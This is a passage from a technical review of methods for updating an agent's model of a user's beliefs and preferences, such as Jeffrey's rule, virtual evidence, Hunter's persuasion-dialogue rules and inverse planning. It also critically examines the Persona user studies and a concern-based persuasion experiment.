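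Correction seems right for the user's first rating of A1, because the robot is trying to estimate the user's own degree of belief and the user is the best authority on that. The robot's starting value of 0.25 for A1 came from counting worlds, and it would be odd to lower the user's rating because of it. Jacobs mentions a multi-agent system whose designers explicitly wanted this behaviour, so that an agent replaces its belief about a shared variable with the one another agent communicates.

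Correction is also right when the user has changed their mind, which will happen often because an exchange of arguments is supposed to change people's minds. In the bridge example, the user may have rated A1 before remembering the notice. The 0.671 is then out of date, and the robot should let A2 override it.

Jeffrey's rule is wrong when the user's two answers are imprecise readings of a belief that has not changed. Suppose the robot asks about A1 twice in slightly different words, and the user ticks 0.7 and then 0.5 without learning anything in between. The rule keeps the 0.5 and discards the 0.7, although neither answer is better.

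If the order of the arguments influences the user, their ratings will already reflect it, and an update rule with its own order effect would add a second one. Jacobs also suggests that order effects may be an advantage in a model of the human mind, since people are sensitive to the order in which they hear things, but for this reason the argument does not apply to the robot.

Some users give an argument without indicating how sure they are. A variant in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) would suit this case. If a statement's probability is below a fixed threshold, the variant raises it to that threshold in the same way as Jeffrey's rule. With a threshold of 0.7, a bare assertion of A2 would raise an estimate of 0.4 to 0.7 but leave an estimate of 0.9 unchanged.

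### Treating the rating as noisy evidence

The robot observes with certainty which box the user ticked. A full Bayesian update would condition on that answer. This requires likelihoods, which are the probabilities of the answer under each hypothesis about what the user believes.

Suppose users tick the level that matches their belief 60 per cent of the time and each neighbouring level 20 per cent of the time. The five levels are equally probable at first. Only a belief of 0.5 or 0.7 could then produce the answers 0.7 and 0.5, and both have the same likelihood, 0.6 × 0.2. The estimate is therefore 0.6, whichever answer comes first. If the user's third answer is 0.7, that level becomes three times as probable as 0.5, and the estimate moves to 0.65. Repeating an answer now changes the estimate, but never moves it beyond the levels the user ticked.

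To apply this to a whole distribution over possible worlds, the robot would have to put probabilities on many candidate distributions, which takes a lot of computation. Pearl's method of virtual evidence takes less. It treats each world as a hypothesis about a user with definite opinions, and the designer only has to state how much more likely an answer is from someone who accepts the argument than from someone who doesn't. Suppose the ratio is 0.671 to 0.329 (about 2 to 1) for the user's rating of A1 and 9 to 1 for the user's statement of A2. The robot multiplies each world's probability by the matching number and rescales the results to add up to 1. The order of multiplication doesn't affect the result, so $d$ ends at 0.23 either way.

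Virtual evidence has two side effects. After the first rating, the robot gives A1 a probability of only 0.40, although the user's answer was 0.671. If the user gives that answer three times, the probability rises to 0.74, which is higher than any answer they gave. This growth is correct if the user either accepts A1 or doesn't and each answer is new evidence of which, but it is an error if the user is 67 per cent sure of A1. After an average rating, Jeffrey's rule would double the probability of A1 from 0.25 to 0.5, while virtual evidence at even odds would leave it at 0.25.

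According to Munk and colleagues, a report that literally gives a distribution calls for Jeffrey's rule, and one that gives a likelihood calls for virtual evidence. A user who says "I'm 70 per cent sure" is giving a distribution. The user's behaviour, such as dragging the route back over the bridge, is closer to a likelihood, because the user hasn't stated a probability.

Suitable likelihood ratios can reproduce Jeffrey's rule, so we can use them to measure how strong an update is. If A2 comes first, raising its probability from 0.25 to 0.9 takes a ratio of 27 to 1. If A2 comes after A1, its probability has to rise from 0.11, which takes a ratio of 73 to 1. The same sentence from the user therefore counts as almost three times as strong in the second case, only because A1 came first.

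Treating the ratings as noisy also resolves the conflict between 0.671 and 0.9. The robot can find the two beliefs that are closest to the reported values and sum to no more than 1. If both ratings have normally distributed errors with the same variance, it subtracts half of the 0.571 excess from each, which gives 0.39 for A1 and 0.61 for A2. These sum to 1, which leaves no probability for the four worlds where neither argument holds, so the robot should reserve a little for them.

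### Hunter's rules for persuasion dialogues

The computer scientist Anthony Hunter developed earlier update rules for apps that try to persuade people to eat better or exercise more. In *Modelling the Persuadee in Asymmetric Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (Hunter, 2015), only the system presents arguments, and it maintains a model of the user to choose among them. Hunter and Potyka (2017), in *Updating Probabilistic Epistemic States in Persuasion Dialogues*, set out three versions of his approach, which redistribute probability among sets of arguments:

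- The naive rule assumes that the user accepts whatever argument comes up. Every set without the argument passes its probability to the same set with the argument added.
- The trusting rule does this too, and also removes every argument that attacks the new one or that the new one attacks.
- The strict rule adds the argument only if the user does not already believe an attacker of it, meaning one with a probability above 0.5.

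If the distribution starts uniform and A1 is followed by a conflicting argument, A2, the naive rule models the user as certain of both, the trusting rule as certain of A2, and the strict rule as certain of A1. None of these rules uses the user's confidence. Hunter and Potyka also define a softer update that transfers only part of the probability. In their example, a 75 per cent transfer raises an argument's probability from 0.8 to 0.95. This update can only raise an argument's probability, so recording doubt requires a separate update with the argument's negation.

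Tang and colleagues adapted the naive and trusting rules to possible worlds as baselines, assigning zero probability to every world where the new argument fails. In their small example, a user states a confidence of only 0.6 in a counterargument, yet the robot's model assigns probability 1 to the only world where the counterargument holds. In the bridge example, only $w_2$ and $w_6$ would have nonzero probability after A2.

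An agent that only deletes hypotheses, without redistributing probability among them, can run out of hypotheses. *Reasons and Options for Updating an Opponent Model in Persuasion Dialogues* (Black and Hunter, 2015) gives an example with numbered facts, relabelled here. The persuader thinks the listener knows either facts 1 and 2 or facts 1 and 3, but the listener knows only fact 2. Facts 1, 2 and 3 together would convince the listener, as would 2, 3 and 4. The persuader states fact 2, and the listener is not convinced. This rules out the second hypothesis, since a listener who already knew facts 1 and 3 would now know all three. The persuader then states fact 3, and the listener is still not convinced, which rules out the first hypothesis for the same reason. With no hypotheses left, the persuader gives up, although one more fact, either 1 or 4, would have convinced the listener. The persuader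 can at least tell from the empty list that it never included the truth. Jeffrey's rule gives no such signal, because its output always looks like an ordinary probability distribution.

Hunter's later rule assigns a belief to each argument directly, without a distribution. In *Persuasion Dialogues via Restricted Interfaces Using Probabilistic Argumentation* (Hunter, 2016), the system offers a menu of counterarguments and the user declares a belief in each. The rule assigns a system argument a belief of 0.2 if the user still believes a counterargument from the menu that followed it, and 0.8 otherwise. A user's argument gets 0.2 if the system has since answered it with an argument the user believes, and otherwise keeps its declared value. In Hunter's smoking example, the user declares a belief of 0.9 that quitting will make them put on weight, and the system replies that they could join a healthy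 eating course. The rule then lowers the belief about weight gain to 0.2 and sets the belief in the case for quitting to 0.8, up from 0.1 at the start.

For the bridge, the rule gives 0.2 to A1 and 0.9 to A2, which plausibly describes the user, though the two values add up to 1.1. If the robot then answers that the notice is out of date and its menu lists no counterargument, A2 falls to 0.2 and A1 rises to 0.8 before the user has reacted, because the rule counts an unanswered reply as successful. Hunter calls 0.2 and 0.8 only indicative and suggests that a more sophisticated version could calculate them from the counterarguments.

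### The normalising baseline

In their 2024 study, Tang and colleagues also tried a simpler rule as a baseline. It gives the number $q$ to each world where the argument holds, leaves the other worlds as they are, and divides everything by the new total. When $q$ is 0.671 for A1, the rule gives A1 a probability of 0.64, which is close. But each world receives the full $q$ instead of a share of it, so the result depends on how many worlds there are. If the designer adds one irrelevant statement to the vocabulary, such as "it is Tuesday", A1 holds in four worlds out of 16 and its probability becomes 0.78. With 20 statements, a user who gives A1 a probability of 0.1 would appear more than 99.99 per cent certain of it. The rule also gives all the worlds where the argument holds the same probability, which erases anything the robot had learned about the differences between them.

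The table gives the final probabilities of A1 and A2, in that order, under each rule.

| Rule | A1, then A2 | A2, then A1 | Effect of repeating a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey's rule | 0.08, 0.90 | 0.67, 0.31 | None |
| Virtual evidence | 0.16, 0.69 | 0.16, 0.69 | Counts as new evidence |
| Closest compatible pair | 0.39, 0.61 | 0.39, 0.61 | Gives that report more weight |
| Naive redistribution | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | None |
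| Trusting redistribution | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | None |
| Strict redistribution | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | None |
| Hunter's 2016 rule | 0.2, 0.9 | Not possible, as the system speaks first | None |
| Normalising baseline | 0.24, 0.67 | 0.60, 0.31 | Moves the estimate further |

### Choosing a rule and spotting failures

Jeffrey's rule is a reasonable default for stated degrees of belief, provided that the agent also stores the dialogue trace. The distribution is consistent after every update, so it contains no sign that two reports conflicted. With the trace, the agent can run these checks:

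1. Has the user heard or remembered anything since they last rated this argument? If so, the new rating should replace the old one. If not, the agent should treat both as noisy readings and combine them.
2. Do the latest reports on two arguments that attack each other add up to more than 1? If they do, the user has changed their mind or used the scale loosely, and the agent should ask which. If they don't, it can keep both by updating the two arguments together.
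3. Does the estimate change much when the agent replays the trace in a different order? For the bridge, 0.088 and 0.68 call for opposite decisions about whether to go on explaining, so one more question is worth the user's time.
4. Is any argument probability exactly 0 or 1? Limiting the values to a range such as 0.01 to 0.99 prevents the division by zero. If an argument holds in none of the worlds on the agent's list, the list itself is too short.
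5. Which statements still have their starting probability? After any rating of A1, the notice is still at 0.5, and the robot should not take this to mean that the user is undecided about it.

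## Fitting the model to one person and what two user studies found

Tang and colleagues estimate the two parameters of Persona's curve, the midpoint $s$ and the clustering $r$, by asking users to rank four short perspectives on the topic from most to least likely, and then looking for the values that best reproduce the ranking. They need the ranking because a user's ratings alone do not determine the parameters.

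### The fitting procedure

Since each perspective stands for a possible world, the agent's distribution also predicts the user's ranking. The agent fits the parameters in six steps:

1. Record the dialogue trace for the round, including the user's confidence in the agent's argument and the counterargument they chose.
2. Ask the user to rank the four perspectives.
3. Take one pair of parameters, convert the confidence values with it, update the distribution, and rank the perspectives by probability.
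4. Calculate the rank correlation between the two rankings, and add up the results for all rounds so far.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for all 72 pairs that the nine values of $s$ and the eight values of $r$ can form.
6. Keep the pair with the highest total and use it to predict the user's ranking in the next round.

After $T$ rounds, the chosen pair is

$$(\hat s, \hat r) = \arg\max_{s,\,r} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \rho\bigl(R_t,\, \hat R_t(s, r)\bigr)$$

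where $R_t$ is the user's ranking in round $t$, $\hat R_t(s,r)$ is the ranking that the parameters produce, and $\rho$ is the rank correlation. One of the 72 pairs, $s = 0.5$ and $r = 1$, leaves every rating as it is, so the agent can also conclude that a user needs no correction.

The ranking is direct evidence of what the user believes, but this procedure uses it only to choose two numbers. If an agent asked for a new ranking after every argument, it would have little need to predict one. The method makes more sense as a short calibration phase, after which the agent stops asking for rankings and relies on the ratings.

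### How much a ranking can settle

Four perspectives have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders. With 72 pairs of parameters, at least three pairs must share the same order, so one round can't identify the right pair for every user. In practice the overlap is much larger, because most of the 24 orders never occur.

The bridge example shows this if we leave out the reopening notice. There are then four worlds, depending on whether the bridge is closed and whether the detour is best. The user rates the robot's argument A1 at 0.7 and replies, with a confidence of 0.9, that the bridge is not closed. The robot applies the curve only to the rating of its own argument. The two worlds with an open bridge each get a probability of 0.45, whatever the parameters. The parameters affect only how the remaining 0.1 is divided between the two worlds with a closed bridge. Of those two, the world where A1 holds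 is more probable if the converted rating is above 0.25.

Of the 72 pairs, 60 convert the rating to a probability above 0.25, 11 to one below 0.25, and one to exactly 0.25. If the user puts the world where A1 holds in third place, those 60 pairs fit equally well and the robot has ruled out only 12. The remaining 60 can still give very different probabilities for the robot's next argument. If the user rates that argument at 0.5, one of the 60 pairs ($s = 0.1$, $r = 8$) converts the rating to a probability of 0.95, and another ($s = 0.7$, $r = 8$) converts it to 0.07.

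The 2024 curve has only one parameter, $\gamma$. All nine values of $\gamma$ that Tang and colleagues tried in 2024 turn a trust of 0.7 into a probability above 0.25, so they all produce the same ranking.

More rounds help, since two rounds allow 576 possible combinations of rankings, but a user who changes their mind slowly will give similar rankings each time, so the extra rounds add less information than they otherwise would. Because so many pairs of $s$ and $r$ tie, the tie-breaking rule matters a great deal. A cautious agent would choose the tied pair closest to $s = 0.5$ and $r = 1$, so that it corrects a user's ratings only when the rankings support a correction. Averaging the predictions of all the tied pairs would also be safer than picking one arbitrarily.

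A good fit to past rankings is weak evidence that the parameters describe the person, because the agent tried 72 settings and kept the best, and some setting may match by luck. Predicting the next round is a fairer test because the agent chooses its parameters before it receives the answer.

### The chance level

Both studies report how many predictions reach a rank correlation of 0.75. For two rankings of four items without ties, the correlation is

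$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d_i^2}{4(4^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{\sum d_i^2}{10}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two positions of item $i$. Identical rankings score 1. Swapping two neighbouring items gives two differences of 1 and a score of 0.8. Every other order scores 0.6 or less. There are three ways to swap neighbours, so 4 of the 24 orders reach 0.75, and a random ranking succeeds 16.7 per cent of the time.

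Ties change this figure. The usual convention gives tied items the average of their positions, and under it the odds depend on the pattern of ties in the agent's estimate:

| Agent's estimate of the four worlds | Highest possible correlation | Random user rankings that reach 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| No ties | 1.00 | 16.7% |
| Top two tied, the others distinct | 0.95 | 8.3% |
| Top two tied, bottom two tied | 0.89 | 16.7% |
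| One clear favourite, the other three tied | 0.77 | 25.0% |

The second row is the pattern in the bridge example. The last row shows the result for an agent that ends up assigning all its probability to one world. That agent gives no information about which worlds come second, third or fourth, but it passes the threshold whenever it picks the user's favourite.

The measure also penalises all swaps of neighbouring perspectives equally. An agent that reverses the user's two most likely perspectives scores 0.8, the same as one that reverses the two least likely, even though the first mistake is much worse for choosing an explanation.

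### The 2024 study

For the 2024 study, Tang and colleagues recruited 150 fluent English speakers through the online platform Prolific and paid them $2 each. They kept the 143 who passed attention checks and gave coherent responses. Participants talked to an AI assistant called Blitzcrank about whether a fictional venue, Luminara Gardens, would suit a company team-building event. The arguments covered topics such as capacity, catering, entertainment and price.

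In each round, participants read Blitzcrank's case, rated their trust in it, chose one of the ready-made counterarguments and ranked the four perspectives. They could stop after two rounds or go on to a third. 44 people stopped and 99 went on, which produced 385 rankings in all.

The full method used the weighting curve together with Jeffrey's rule. The three baselines removed the curve, replaced Jeffrey's rule with the simpler normalising update, or did both. Arranging the four results by component shows how much each one contributes to the share of correlations at or above 0.75:

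| | Normalising update | Jeffrey's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings used as stated | 46% | 50% |
| Ratings converted with the curve | 46% | 55% |

All four are well above chance. The curve adds 5 percentage points with Jeffrey's rule, or about 19 of the 385 rankings. It adds nothing with the normalising update, which the paper explains is insensitive to the choice of $\gamma$.

Even this lead may overstate the curve's benefit. Tang and colleagues tried nine values of $\gamma$ and found that 0.7 gave the best results, using data from the same participants as the comparison. The method without the curve had no parameter to choose, so picking the best of nine results would likely give the curve some lead even if it were useless. The paper tests the rise in participants' trust for statistical significance but not this difference in accuracy.

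Tang and colleagues also fitted $\gamma$ to each person in three ways. The first, an upper bound, used all of a person's rankings, including the ones being predicted. "Personalization I" used every round before the last to predict the last one, and "Personalization II" used only the first round to predict all the later ones. The upper bound necessarily did best. Personalization I did better than Personalization II, which they attribute to the additional data.

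Personalization I may also have done better because it predicted different rounds. For people who stayed for three rounds, it predicted only the third, while Personalization II predicted the second and third. If third-round rankings are easier to predict, Personalization I would have done better even without learning more about the person. To separate the two explanations, both variants would have to predict the same round.

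### The 2025 study

The 2025 study used Blitzcrank and Luminara Gardens again, with more people and longer conversations. Tang and colleagues recruited 200 participants and kept 184. Persona's results begin with round 2 because it predicted each round after fitting its parameters to the earlier ones. The table compares Persona with the same update applied to the ratings as stated.

| Round | Persona | Update without the curve | Persona's lead, in participants |
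|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.5% | 32.6% | 9 |
| 3 | 39.1% | 35.3% | 7 |
| 4 | 40.8% | 38.0% | 5 |
| 5 | 46.7% | 45.1% | 3 |

Persona is clearly better than random ranking in every round. By round 5, it reaches the threshold for 86 of the 184 participants, compared with about 31 expected by chance, but still misses it for more than half of them.

These figures are lower than the 55 per cent of 2024, partly because the test is harder: the earlier figure included first-round rankings and used a $\gamma$ chosen from the same answers. But the update without the curve, which has nothing to fit, also fell from 50 per cent in 2024 to between 33 and 45 per cent in 2025. The menus, the scale and the length of the conversation all changed between the two studies, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

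### What the weighting curve adds

Most of Persona's success comes from the update. In round 2, Persona scores 20.8 points above chance, and the update without the curve accounts for 15.9 of them. In round 5, it accounts for 28.4 of 30 points, and the difference between Persona and the update alone was not statistically significant ($p = 0.426$). Persona's lead over the update alone in estimating participants' belief in individual arguments was also not significant ($p = 0.569$).

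The curve may still help, even though the result was not significant. With 184 people, the 95 per cent margin of error on a share near one half is about 7 points, so an improvement of 2 or 3 points could easily go undetected. However, the data make it doubtful that personal fitting improves as the agent gets more rankings. The agent has one ranking to learn from in round 2 and four in round 5. If the rankings gradually revealed each person's habits, Persona's lead should grow over those rounds, but it falls from nine participants to three.

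The lead could have fallen by chance, since the numbers are small. Or the longer dialogue may provide enough evidence that a distortion in any one rating no longer changes the order of the perspectives. In that case, the curve would still be useful in very short conversations, although the agent has the least data for fitting it there.

Persona's share rises by 9.2 points between rounds 2 and 5, but the update without the curve rises by 12.5 points over the same rounds, even though it learns nothing about how the person uses the scale. Persona's rise therefore doesn't by itself show that it is adapting to its user. Later rankings seem to be easier to predict for any method that keeps track of the arguments. This pattern also weakens the case that Personalization I won in 2024 because it had more data.

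Rank correlation is a poor test of the curve, because the curve changes the size of the probabilities and the score depends only on their order. An agent that gives the four worlds probabilities of 0.85, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01 gets the same score as one that gives them 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22. Yet the first agent would treat the user as nearly convinced, while the second would go on asking questions. The curve could make the probabilities much more or much less accurate without changing their ranking. To find out which, a study would have to ask participants for probabilities, or have the agent act on its estimate and see whether it acted well.

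Based on the two studies, an agent that only needs to predict which perspective a user finds more likely can skip the curve and the calibration phase. It would lose a few percentage points at most, and the user would not have to provide the rankings.

### The comparison with Hunter's methods

Tang and colleagues conclude that Persona "outperforms state-of-the-art methods". They compared it with Hunter's naive and trusting rules, adapted to possible worlds, and with his 2016 rule.

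The comparison puts these methods at several disadvantages. Luminara Gardens participants responded in every round, unlike the users Hunter considered in 2015. The adapted rules also leave out the confidence values that Persona used. The results for these rules and for the update without the curve both show that confidence is worth recording.

The adapted rules also produce many ties because they assign zeros. If the latest argument holds in just one world, the agent can't score above 0.77. The threshold of 0.75 is lenient here, since naming the user's favourite is enough to pass. The same estimates would look worse if average correlations were compared, so the size of Persona's lead depends partly on the summary used.

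The 2016 rule needs the user's belief in every counterargument on the menu, but Blitzcrank's users chose one and said nothing about the rest. A user who found two objections convincing could report only one.

Persona could also be fitted to each participant by selecting from 72 settings, while Hunter's rule kept fixed values of 0.2 and 0.8. Hunter expected a designer to build the user model by querying the user or learning from earlier dialogues with similar people, and he pointed to variants for more credulous and more sceptical users. A fairer comparison would have fitted Hunter's two values, and the choice of variant, to the same early rounds used to fit Persona.

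A newer paper by Hunter, Polberg and Potyka, *Updating Belief in Arguments in Epistemic Graphs*, studies how to revise a probability distribution when new constraints arrive, with arguments that can support as well as attack each other. Its approach is closer to what Persona does than the 2015 and 2016 rules are, but it was not among the baselines. The results show that Persona does better than some of Hunter's early, untuned methods in a setting they were not made for, which is a weaker claim than "state of the art".

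The strongest competitor may be a much simpler agent that predicts the user's next ranking will be the same as their last, which the procedure already asks for after each round. This prediction would be right whenever an argument didn't persuade the user. Beating it would therefore show that the model can follow changes of belief, which beating a random ranking doesn't show.

### Rising trust

The 2024 study had a second hypothesis, that participants' trust in the assistant would grow during the conversation. It did, on a scale where average trust is 0.5 and high trust is 0.7:

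| Average trust in Blitzcrank's arguments | Two-round group (44) | Three-round group (99) |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.511 | 0.508 |
| Round 2 | 0.634 | 0.552 |
| Round 3 | – | 0.662 |

Tang and colleagues tested each increase separately and found all three significant at the 0.05 level. The evidence is weakest for the increase from round 1 to round 2 in the larger group, with $p = 0.043$. A standard correction for three tests lowers the threshold to about 0.017, and this increase would no longer be significant, though the other two easily would. The 2025 study has the same problem on a larger scale, since it compares several methods over several rounds without correcting for the number of tests. If there were no real differences, twelve independent tests at the 0.05 level would have a 46 per cent chance of producing at least one significant result.

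Participants decided for themselves when to stop, which also affects the two averages. The groups' trust was almost identical in round 1, but in round 2 it averaged 0.634 among those who then left and 0.552 among those who stayed. One plausible reading is that people stopped once Blitzcrank had convinced them. The steep rise in the smaller group would then come partly from selection, because that group would include more people who happened to give a high second rating. Across all 143 participants, average trust rose from 0.509 to 0.577, as if one person in three had moved from average to high trust and nobody else had changed.

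The study gives no reason to think the rise in trust is a benefit of the framework, though the paper presents it as one. The designers prepared the arguments and counterarguments in advance, and the procedure has no step in which Blitzcrank uses its estimate of the participant to decide what to say. An assistant with no human model could have given the same arguments and gained the same trust. Trust may have risen because the later arguments were better, or because participants liked getting an answer to their objection, grew used to the assistant, or guessed what the researchers hoped to see.

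Neither study had a control group that could separate these explanations. A suitable control group would hear as many arguments as the other participants, but from an assistant that chose them without an estimate of the user. Even then, higher trust would be a doubtful measure of success. Luminara Gardens doesn't exist, so no participant could be wrong to distrust a claim about it, and an assistant that argued persuasively for a bad venue would score just as well.

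Rising trust also causes a problem for the fitting procedure, because Persona assumes that $s$ and $r$ stay the same throughout a conversation. The 2024 paper states that it has no separate measure of a user's overall trust in the agent. If a user comes to trust Blitzcrank more and starts ticking 0.7 where they used to tick 0.5, the agent will record a stronger belief in each new argument, when in fact the user has changed their standard for a rating. Parameters fitted to the first two rounds would then be out of date by the fifth. This could be another reason why Persona's lead shrinks, but the published comparisons can't confirm it.

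### One venue and four perspectives

An invented venue ensures that no participant knows more about it than another. It also suits the method unusually well, because the uniform starting distribution is close to the truth for a place that nobody has heard of. With real topics, the starting estimate will often be wrong. For example, a user whose delivery robot avoids a bridge may have driven over that bridge in the morning. The agent then has to correct its starting estimate as well as follow the conversation.

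The ready-made counterarguments also make prediction easier. The rankings may agree largely because people rank highly whatever fits the objection they have just picked. A simple check would be to rank the perspectives by the last counterargument alone and see how much of the 45 per cent in round 5 remains.

Participants can rank four perspectives without much trouble, but with so few, a good match could easily be due to chance. With eight, only about 2 per cent of random rankings would reach 0.75, so a match would be much better evidence about the parameters. People would find eight perspectives tedious to rank, though they could compare a few pairs instead.

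Tang and colleagues describe the 2024 work as in its early stages and name the limited sample and the single topic among its weaknesses. The 2025 study enlarged the sample but kept the same topic. Other data would be needed to tell whether the update would do as well with beliefs that people held before the conversation.

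## Inferring preferences together with beliefs

In both papers, Tang and her co-authors estimate what the user believes but not what the user wants. The bridge example has so far hidden this gap, because the statement $d$, that the detour is the best route, doesn't specify what "best" means. If the robot means the safest route and the user means the fastest, the user can accept every fact the robot knows and still reject $d$. A distribution over possible worlds would record this user as doubting that a closure makes the detour best. The robot would then keep presenting facts about roads to someone who wants the parcel sooner.

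A planning model represents preferences in its cost function. Model reconciliation treats differences between the user's planning model and the robot's as gaps for the robot to fill, which makes sense when the user's model is missing a precondition. But a user who assigns a higher cost to delay than the robot does has a different preference, so telling them the robot's costs doesn't correct a mistake.

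### One override and four possible users

Suppose the user overrides the detour and sends the robot over the bridge without giving a reason. The user may believe the bridge is open or closed, and may care most about speed or safety. Before the override, the robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to the user believing the bridge is open and 0.7 to the user preferring speed, and it treats the two as independent. It also estimates how likely a user with each combination of belief and preference would be to override the detour. Even a user who believes the bridge is closed might override it, for example because they expect a small robot to get past the barrier.

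| User | Prior | Chance of an override | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes open, wants speed | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.3150 | 0.603 |
| Believes open, wants safety | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.0600 | 0.115 |
| Believes closed, wants speed | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.1400 | 0.268 |
| Believes closed, wants safety | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.0075 | 0.014 |

Dividing each product by their total, 0.5225, gives the posteriors. The probability that the user believes the bridge is open rises from 0.5 to 0.72, and the probability that they care most about speed rises from 0.7 to 0.87. There is still a 0.28 probability that the user already thinks the bridge is closed, in which case telling them so would explain nothing.

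The robot also needs the user's preferences to predict the effect of a successful explanation. If it convinced the user that the bridge is closed, and their priorities stayed the same, the chance of another override would fall from 0.70 to 0.35. A robot that assumed every user was safety-minded would predict a fall to 0.05.

The robot can separate the cases by asking, "Do you think the bridge is open?" If the user says yes, the robot should explain that the bridge is closed. If the user says no, the probability that they care most about speed rises to 0.95, and the robot should explain how long the detour takes or reconsider its plan. Asking about priorities would be less useful because the user probably believes the bridge is open whatever they answer, with probability 0.69 if they want speed and 0.89 if they want safety.

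Those two figures also show that belief and preference are no longer independent. A safety-minded person would rarely choose a bridge they thought was closed, so learning that the user is safety-minded makes it more likely that they think the bridge is open.

### Inverse planning

The calculation above is a small case of inverse planning, also called Bayesian theory of mind. Psychologists use "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to people. A planner works out which action suits a given set of beliefs and preferences. Inverse planning starts from the action and works out which beliefs and preferences would make it a sensible choice:

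$$P(b, g \mid a) \propto P(a \mid b, g)\, P(b)\, P(g)$$

Here $b$ is the belief, $g$ the preference or goal, and $a$ the action. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a network in which belief and desire both lead to action. The same network can predict an action from a mental state or infer a mental state from an action.

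The chance of each action usually comes from an assumption that people choose roughly rationally. A common version gives better actions exponentially higher probabilities:

$$P(a \mid b, g) = \frac{e^{\beta U(a, b, g)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta U(a', b, g)}}$$

$U$ is how good the action looks to someone with that belief and preference, and $\beta$ is how reliably people choose the better option. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random. With two options and $\beta = 1$, the override chance of 0.9 means the bridge looks 2.2 units better than the detour, and the chance of 0.05 means it looks 2.9 units worse.

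The designer has to choose $\beta$, and the result depends on it. If $\beta$ is 2, the probability that the user believes the bridge is open rises to 0.78 after the override. If $\beta$ is 0.5, it rises only to 0.64, because the override is more likely to have been careless.

### Different users who act alike

In the table, a safety-minded user who believes the bridge is open and a user in a hurry who believes it is closed both have a 0.4 chance of overriding the detour. Suppose the user overrides it on 40 out of 100 similar deliveries, with the same belief and priority throughout. The robot can then practically rule out the users who would override 90 or 5 per cent of the time. The remaining two have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, in the same ratio as before the first delivery, so the 100 observations don't help the robot tell them apart.

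Inferring preferences together with beliefs is an identification problem. Many pairs of belief and preference predict the same behaviour, so the robot can't distinguish them by observing more of that behaviour. It needs evidence about which the pairs make different predictions.

The robot can learn about the user's belief about the bridge from a choice that does not involve the bridge. Suppose the user has to choose between a fast main road and a slow, quiet street. People who want speed take the main road 90 per cent of the time, and people who want safety take it 20 per cent of the time. If the user takes the main road, the probability that they are in a hurry and think the bridge is closed rises from 0.7 to 0.91.

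Changes in behaviour over time can also help, because preferences tend to last longer than beliefs about particular facts. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, built this idea into a neural network. Their simulated pedestrians walked to one of 24 destinations, such as places to eat or attend class. All were open, but some pedestrians wrongly believed that up to five were closed. The network compared each pedestrian's usual destinations with their recent ones. If someone stopped going to a favourite café, this suggested they thought it had closed.

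The network recovered preferences much more accurately than false beliefs. Its F1 score for identifying the places a pedestrian believed to be closed was 33.3 per cent. This is a weak result, because a program that labelled every place closed would score roughly 20 to 30 per cent if the belief patterns in the data were equally common. The training data also included each simulated pedestrian's actual beliefs, which no designer has for real users.

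When Doering and colleagues removed the belief component, the network's accuracy in predicting destinations changed by less than one percentage point. An agent can therefore predict what people do without knowing what they believe, so an agent that explains its plans cannot treat good predictions of the user's actions as proof that its human model is good.

They also tested an inverse planner that used a roughly correct model of how the pedestrians moved. Halfway along a path, it identified the right destination 34.8 per cent of the time, compared with 36.3 per cent for the network. With the whole path, it was right 93.1 per cent of the time, compared with 55.6 per cent for the network. The planner did better on whole paths because it had an accurate model of how the pedestrians chose their routes. The simulator's designers could supply that model, but a robot observing a real user would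 have to rely on a guess.

### Beliefs and concerns in persuasion

The words a user chooses also provide evidence. If one user objects to the length of the detour and another objects to its safety, their objections suggest different priorities, even if both believe the same facts.

Hadoux and Hunter (2019), in *Comfort or safety?*, studied such priorities, which they call concerns, using arguments about cycling in the city. Each argument touched on one or more of eight concerns, including time, health, safety and comfort. Participants asked to pick the most persuasive counterargument from a list tended to pick one that matched their stated preferences among the concerns. In a test with 99 people, a chatbot that chose replies to suit the user's predicted concerns was more persuasive than one that chose them at random.

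Hadoux and colleagues later combined concerns with beliefs, treating the two as separate dimensions. Two students may both worry about their health but disagree about whether giving up smoking leads to weight gain or weight loss. Two people who believe the same claims about a hospital charity may differ in whether they care more about cancer research or hearing aids.

Their program gives every possible dialogue a reward, which is the product of a concern score and the user's predicted belief in the program's main claim at the end. For one turn, the concern score is

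$$1 - \frac{1}{|K|\,|U|} \sum_{C \in K} \sum_{C' \in U} s(C', C)$$

where $K$ is the set of concerns that the program's arguments address, $U$ is the set of concerns that only the arguments it passed over would have addressed, and $s(C', C)$ is the share of people who rank $C'$ above $C$. The program averages this score over its turns.

In the bridge example, suppose the robot can argue either that the detour is safer or that it adds only four minutes. Suppose also that 80 per cent of people like the user rank time above safety. The safety argument then scores 0.2 and the time argument 0.8. Since the reward is a product, an argument that suits the user's priorities still has a low reward if it is unlikely to convince the user.

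Their study was about whether British universities should keep charging students £9,000 a year. They wrote 146 arguments and asked groups of 80 people how much they believed them. Another 110 people ranked the concerns and answered questions about their personality and background. The researchers used these answers to build decision trees that predict how a new person would rank each pair of concerns. The program chose a reply by simulating 1,000 continuations of the dialogue and picking the one with the best expected reward.

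In the main experiment, 126 people talked to this program and 119 to a baseline that chose counterarguments at random. Both systems argued against the participant's view, and participants rated their opinion from -3 to 3 before and after the conversation.

| | Tailored program (126) | Random baseline (119) |
|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the program's view | 65 (51.6%) | 58 (48.7%) |
| Moved away from it | 52 (41.3%) | 44 (37.0%) |
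| Did not change | 9 (7.1%) | 17 (14.3%) |
| Average change | 0.162 | 0.139 |

The change in opinion was statistically significant for the tailored program but not for the baseline, so Hadoux and colleagues conclude that tailoring helps, though they call the gains modest. However, these tests compare each group's opinions before and after the conversation, so they do not show that one program did better than the other. The share of people who moved towards the program's view differed by 2.9 percentage points between the groups, and the 95 per cent margin of error for groups of this size is about 12.5 points.

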